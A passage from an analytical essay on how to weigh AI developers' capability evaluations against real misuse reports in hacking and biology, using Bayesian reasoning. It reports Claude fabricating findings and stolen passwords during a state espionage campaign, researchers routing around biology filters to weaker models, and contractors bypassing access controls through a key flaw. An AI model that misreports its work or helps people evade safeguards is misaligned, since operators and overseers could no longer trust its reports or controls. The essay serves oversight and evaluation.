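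That wording describes the attackers rather than the individual attacks. If ten gangs each carried out 100 attacks, and eight of the gangs used AI in just one attack each, 80 per cent of the attacks would come from gangs that use AI, but only 0.8 per cent would involve AI. Soon afterwards, in September 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) dropped this distinction, reporting that more than 2,272 attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and calling the data comprehensive.

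Beaumont objected that, without evidence, the paper labelled almost every major ransomware group an AI user, including Emotet, which had been defunct for years. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan took the paper down after he and other specialists ridiculed it. According to Techzine, the school promised a revised version.

Beaumont's own conclusion went too far in the other direction. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", because the firms that respond to attacks still find stolen passwords and unpatched devices behind them. But those are ways into a system, and an attacker can use AI to exploit them, as the firewall attacker did with weak passwords.

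Outsiders could correct both stories because they had evidence of their own. The New York researchers recognised their program, and specialists who track ransomware gangs could compare the paper with their own records. Few outsiders have such evidence about a campaign that only the provider can see in full, or about the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied.

### Checking the laboratories

A developer's own evaluation can be just as hard to check, since the developer chooses the tasks, runs the model, marks the answers and decides what to publish. Developers often keep the tasks secret, with good reason, since published tasks could help attackers or end up in later models' training data. But readers then can't judge whether the tasks were too easy, too hard or badly marked.

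*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed by early 2025. Meta published one sentence about its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, stating that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift" from its Llama 3.1 model, and didn't say there whether the model's safeguards were on. In separate hacking tests that Meta described as "without guardrails", the models still refused some requests.

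Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without defining the term, and published no results with safeguards. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 model. OpenAI did best, publishing detailed results for its o1 model before and after safeguards were added. These findings describe early 2025, and some practices have since changed.

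Bowen and his colleagues, all at the research organisation FAR.AI, want developers to report test results both with and without safeguards. Suppose that two models each complete 5 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks with their safeguards on. The first never refuses but can do only 5 per cent of the tasks, while the second can do them all but refuses 95 per cent of the time. A reader who saw only the results with safeguards couldn't tell the two apart. If attackers found a way round the safeguards, the first model would still complete 5 per cent of the tasks, but the second would complete all of them. The second might be acceptable on a company's own servers, with close monitoring, but publishing its weights would be reckless.

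Results from tests without safeguards aren't enough on their own, because they can't show how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues point out that even results with safeguards give only a lower bound on the harm attackers could do, since people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Publishing both kinds of results would also make it easier to compare tests with real-world misuse, because people who misuse a public model normally face its safeguards, while some tests switch them off.

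Where publishing details would be dangerous, Bowen and colleagues propose that developers give the full methods and results to government bodies, which could verify them. Verification would require better access than most outside evaluators had at the time, when they could test models only with safeguards on. AISI has since tested models with safeguards off. But access can still depend on the developer's consent. Graham told Congress that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Claude before release under voluntary agreements, and he recommended establishing the centre in law.

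Third-party testing gives readers a source other than the developer, but it doesn't let everyone else repeat the test. An outsider who wanted to rerun GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on Zero Energy would need AISI's simulated network and a version of the model without safeguards. Readers know that a setup error gave the models a head start because AISI disclosed it, and they couldn't have learned this from the score alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro is easier to check, since anyone can download its weights and run the same model years from now. If a model exists only on a company's servers, nobody can repeat the test after the company retires it.

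Even so, evaluations have a large advantage in establishing whether a model worked alone, which indicators can't show. A tester decides in advance what help people will give, and can record every command and count the failures. If an auditor doubts that the model worked alone, the tester can produce the record or run the test again, but nobody can rerun GTG-1002's campaign without its operators.

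Commercial interests complicate both kinds of evidence. One practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems escaping control, suspected that dramatic stories about AI's behaviour may serve companies' commercial and investor relations. The study recommends treating AI companies as interested parties and checking their reports against independent technical evidence.

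Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their models can do. A high score on a hacking test advertises a powerful model, but it may also bring calls for restrictions, so a developer that wants a quick release may prefer a low one. A misuse report is embarrassing, but it can also make the product look impressive. Graham told Congress that Chinese operators had misused an American model because American technology is "the state-of-the-art", and he used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. These incentives don't make the reports false, but readers can't correct for bias simply by discounting every claim, since some may be understated.

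A company's admissions deserve more weight than its other claims when they weaken its own story. Anthropic had little to gain by revealing that Claude made up passwords it claimed to have stolen, or that people had done the hardest part of building the system, and both admissions made its headline claim less impressive.

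## Cyber operations and biology compared

Outsiders can compare a developer's hacking tests with real attacks from a few months later, but the published misuse cases in biology consist of worrying research, and none led to a known attack.

### What Anthropic tested in May 2025

When Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it had formal thresholds for biology but none for hacking, which it said required "ongoing assessment". It did describe two levels of concern about hacking. At the lower level, AI would help unsophisticated groups attack poorly defended targets, or let elite attackers run many more operations at once, possibly with software that experts had built around the model. At the higher level, AI could let a state with few resources operate like one of the world's best hacking groups.

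Anthropic gave the models a code editor, a command line and standard hacking tools, and counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. The table shows totals across the five challenge categories with published scores.

| Difficulty (estimated time for an expert) | Challenges | Opus 4 solved | Sonnet 4 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 1.5 hours) | 29 | 23 | 21 |
| Medium (1.5 to 4 hours) | 15 | 5 | 2 |
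| Hard (well over 4 hours) | 14 | 3 | 2 |

Most of these were self-contained puzzles. Anthropic thought attacks on whole networks were better indicators of catastrophic risk, and Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges. No earlier Claude model had solved any of them without assistance. In the most realistic test, Opus 4 used specialised software to attack three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each. Anthropic said Opus 4 generally did better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three, but it published no scores and didn't test Sonnet 4 on them.

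The company concluded that neither model had "catastrophically risky" hacking abilities. In July, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) added findings from its testing partner, Pattern Labs. Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach and carrying out multi-step attacks, but it still had trouble sticking to a long plan when it met an unexpected obstacle.

### What attackers did four months later

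By mid-September 2025 the Chinese state group GTG-1002 was using Claude, inside a purpose-built framework, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic reported that the group used Claude Code, but didn't name the model behind it. It could plausibly have been Opus 4, Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, an August update with its own addendum, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The group may also have used more than one model, so the May tests can only be compared with the campaign loosely, as evidence about one generation of models.

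In May, Anthropic had anticipated this kind of attack almost exactly, describing an elite group that runs many operations in parallel with expert-built software around the model. Its test on the three simulated networks also measured roughly the right ability. But Anthropic published no score and didn't say what result would have alarmed it, so readers couldn't have used the test to predict how many of 30 real organisations such a group would get into.

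The tests gave some warning of the problems GTG-1002 would have. Opus 4 had trouble with long plans, which is consistent with the group's reliance on a framework to divide up the work. The puzzles were much less likely to reveal how often Claude would invent findings, because a model allowed 30 attempts could submit 29 made-up answers and one correct one and still get full marks. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, had to check Claude's false reports.

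Whether Anthropic's conclusion was right depends on what counts as catastrophic. The company estimated that a typical attack on a large company does between one million and tens of millions of dollars in damage, and that all cyberattacks directly cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If GTG-1002 had carried out five successful intrusions costing $10 million each, the total would be 0.05 per cent of the lower annual figure. Repair costs are a poor measure of the harm from espionage, which depends on what the spies learned, but no public evidence suggests a catastrophe. Anthropic's conclusion therefore still holds, but readers could not learn from it whether a state could soon use Claude to break into real organisations.

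Evidence for Anthropic's other concern, unsophisticated attackers, came later. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes individuals running multi-victim campaigns that would have needed a team of skilled operators a year earlier. In one intrusion linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The report's cases date from December 2025 onwards and may involve newer models, so they are weaker evidence about the May 2025 tests.

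### Novices in a real laboratory

Models from the same generation gave novices much less help in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

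The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a modified virus of the kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which participants had used AI.

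The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either reducing the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

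The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis after the trial, so it is only suggestive.

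When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. So few people did that the trial was too small to detect a benefit reliably. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. With the usual 5 per cent rate of false positives, the trial's null result should lower their belief in a doubling only from 50 to about 40 per cent. If they had considered a tripling instead, their belief in it should fall to 22 per cent. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't help novices enormously, but poor evidence that they didn't help at all.

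Models from the same period clearly helped novices in the computer-based trial, so much of the benefit may be lost when people have to do the physical work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials. People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine.

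More skilled users might have got more out of the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But a real project would be harder in some ways, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and today's models are more than a year newer.

Biology also makes it harder to benefit from repeated attempts. In the May 2025 system card, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each. The company preferred the lower figure because a biological attacker couldn't tell which answers were right, whereas a hacker usually can.

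### Working scientists with hidden identities

The people in Anthropic's September 2026 biology cases were working scientists, and the company does not assert that they intended harm. It was concerned because their research could support weapons development and because they, or the services they used, evaded its controls. It cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought their work was basic or defensive. Even an honest scientist may therefore not know what a project is for.

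In one case, safeguards seem to have made a large difference. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a dangerous form of bird flu. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, both from the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that Claude provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have given. This is the company's own judgement, but it is consistent with these models' poor results on its tests of expert biology.

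The safeguards did less in three other cases. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this because the research aimed to weaken the virus. Two toxin projects also went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from making known weapons. In all three cases, Claude had given much of the help before Anthropic acted, although the Associated Press report *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) repeats the company's statement that it blocked each malicious activity it identified.

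The cases are weak evidence of what Claude can do. Scientists would ask for help with a grant application whether or not the model could design a weapon, and a polished application doesn't show that the experiments would work. The cases are better evidence of demand for its help. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

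Anthropic argues that evaluations can't "concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use a capability to develop biological weapons. In an evaluation, the tester chooses the task and supplies the motive. A real weapons project needs people who want a weapon and have the laboratory, materials and practical skill to make one, and a test score doesn't measure how likely it is that such people exist. This is a good reason not to treat a score as the probability of an attack, but the score is no less informative about what the model could contribute if such people did exist.

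The company adds stronger safeguards without waiting for proof of intent. It says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

### The judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

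When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, then changed the threshold. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A model that greatly helps an expert without replacing one could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

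Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results. Participants each worked on one of two scenarios, and 27 of the 32 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

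If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is 7.5 times as long as 16 hours. That would be a large saving, but experts are valuable partly because they recognise when a plan won't work, and the low feasibility scores suggest that the model can't yet replace that judgement. The time savings are also opinions, since the quoted results don't include a group that attempted the scenarios without the model.

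Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold, but he wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that its methods would detect a step change in ability before it mattered. His concern is reasonable, because a company that compares each model with the last may see a series of modest improvements and never a clear point at which to act. If Anthropic set a number in advance, it would still have to judge which score amounts to replacing an expert, but it would do so before seeing the results.

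In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR points out that the company depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work.

### Combining a positive test with a year of silence

We can combine test results and misuse records using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose we start 30 per cent confident that a model has some dangerous capability, and the model then tests positive. The chance of a positive result is 80 per cent if the model has the capability and 20 per cent if it doesn't, so the result is four times as likely if the capability exists.

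Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability and 240 of those would test positive. Of the other 700, 140 would test positive by mistake. So 240 of the 380 models that test positive, or 63 per cent, would have the capability. Real tests can produce false positives. In its 2025 biology tests, Anthropic found that models could recall or look up published results to score very highly on some tasks that were meant to test analysis.

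Now suppose a year passes and nobody detects any misuse that depends on the capability. The new odds are

odds after the year = odds before × P(silence if the capability exists) ÷ P(silence if it doesn't)

Before the year, the odds are 240 to 140, or about 1.71. The table shows two possible results.

| Kind of misuse | P(silence) with the capability | P(silence) without it | Belief after a silent year |
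|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and hard to detect | 0.90 | 0.99 | 61% |
| Common and often detected | 0.1 | 0.9 | 16% |

In the first case, a lack of reported misuse is almost as likely with the capability as without it, so it barely affects our belief that the capability exists. In the second, a lack of reports would be surprising if the capability existed, and it outweighs the positive test. Misuse can be reported even without the capability, because investigators can mistakenly attribute an incident to it.

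Few people are likely to attempt a biological attack, and their work may take years and look like legitimate research. If two people a year tried to use a dangerous AI capability in biology, and each had a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, there would be a 90 per cent chance that neither was noticed. Hacking involves many more attackers, and victims often notice the damage. With 1,000 attackers, each would need only a 0.23 per cent chance of being noticed to reduce the chance that none was noticed to 10 per cent. A lack of observed misuse can therefore be much stronger evidence against a dangerous AI capability in hacking than in biology, even if each hacker is much less likely to be noticed.

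The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters didn't run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors, who generated around 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off logging, so the company's reviewers never saw this traffic. When nobody is checking for misuse, none will be found whether or not the model is dangerous, so the absence of reports should not change anyone's belief about the danger.

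Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is better evidence than an absence of reports when nobody is monitoring, but it still resembles the first case, because probably very few of the contractors wanted to build a weapon.

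A detected case would be strong evidence of the capability in either field. With the same invented figures, detection is ten times as likely with the capability as without it in biology, and nine times as likely in hacking, so a case in either field would raise our belief from 63 to about 94 per cent. This applies only to misuse that seems to require the capability, so the cases of scientists getting help with grant applications and data analysis would have much less effect. Many hacking cases have already been detected, so the absence of detected cases is useful in that field mainly for judging new models or specific abilities that haven't appeared in an attack.

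### When few attackers can use the model

In both fields, a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence that the newest models lack dangerous capabilities, because few people who would misuse these models can access their full capabilities. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

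The next table repeats the calculation with less access. It assumes that incidents occur independently and that cutting access to a tenth also cuts the expected number of detected incidents, including false detections, to a tenth.

| Would-be misusers with access | Biology: belief after a silent year | Hacking: belief after a silent year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 16% |
| One in ten | 63% | 58% |
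| One in 100 | 63% | 63% |

When only one in 100 has access, a year without observed misuse is almost no evidence in either field, and belief in the dangerous capability stays where the positive test left it. Limited access weakens this evidence much more in hacking, because a year without misuse was much stronger evidence there to begin with.

Even these figures may overstate how much the absence of known misuse can tell us. Restrictions are most likely to stop careless or unskilled people, and those who get past them may be better at avoiding detection. The Next Web reports that a few contractors got past restrictions by exploiting a flaw to obtain an access key, and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. That model was exposed for about two weeks without its biology filters, and Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip.

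A positive test result may also make detected attacks less likely, because it can lead the developer to restrict the model. A year without detected attacks would then not show that the test was wrong, since the restrictions could explain it. The developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can't restrict access in this way, so a year without detected attacks would be more informative, provided that investigators could tell which model attackers had used.
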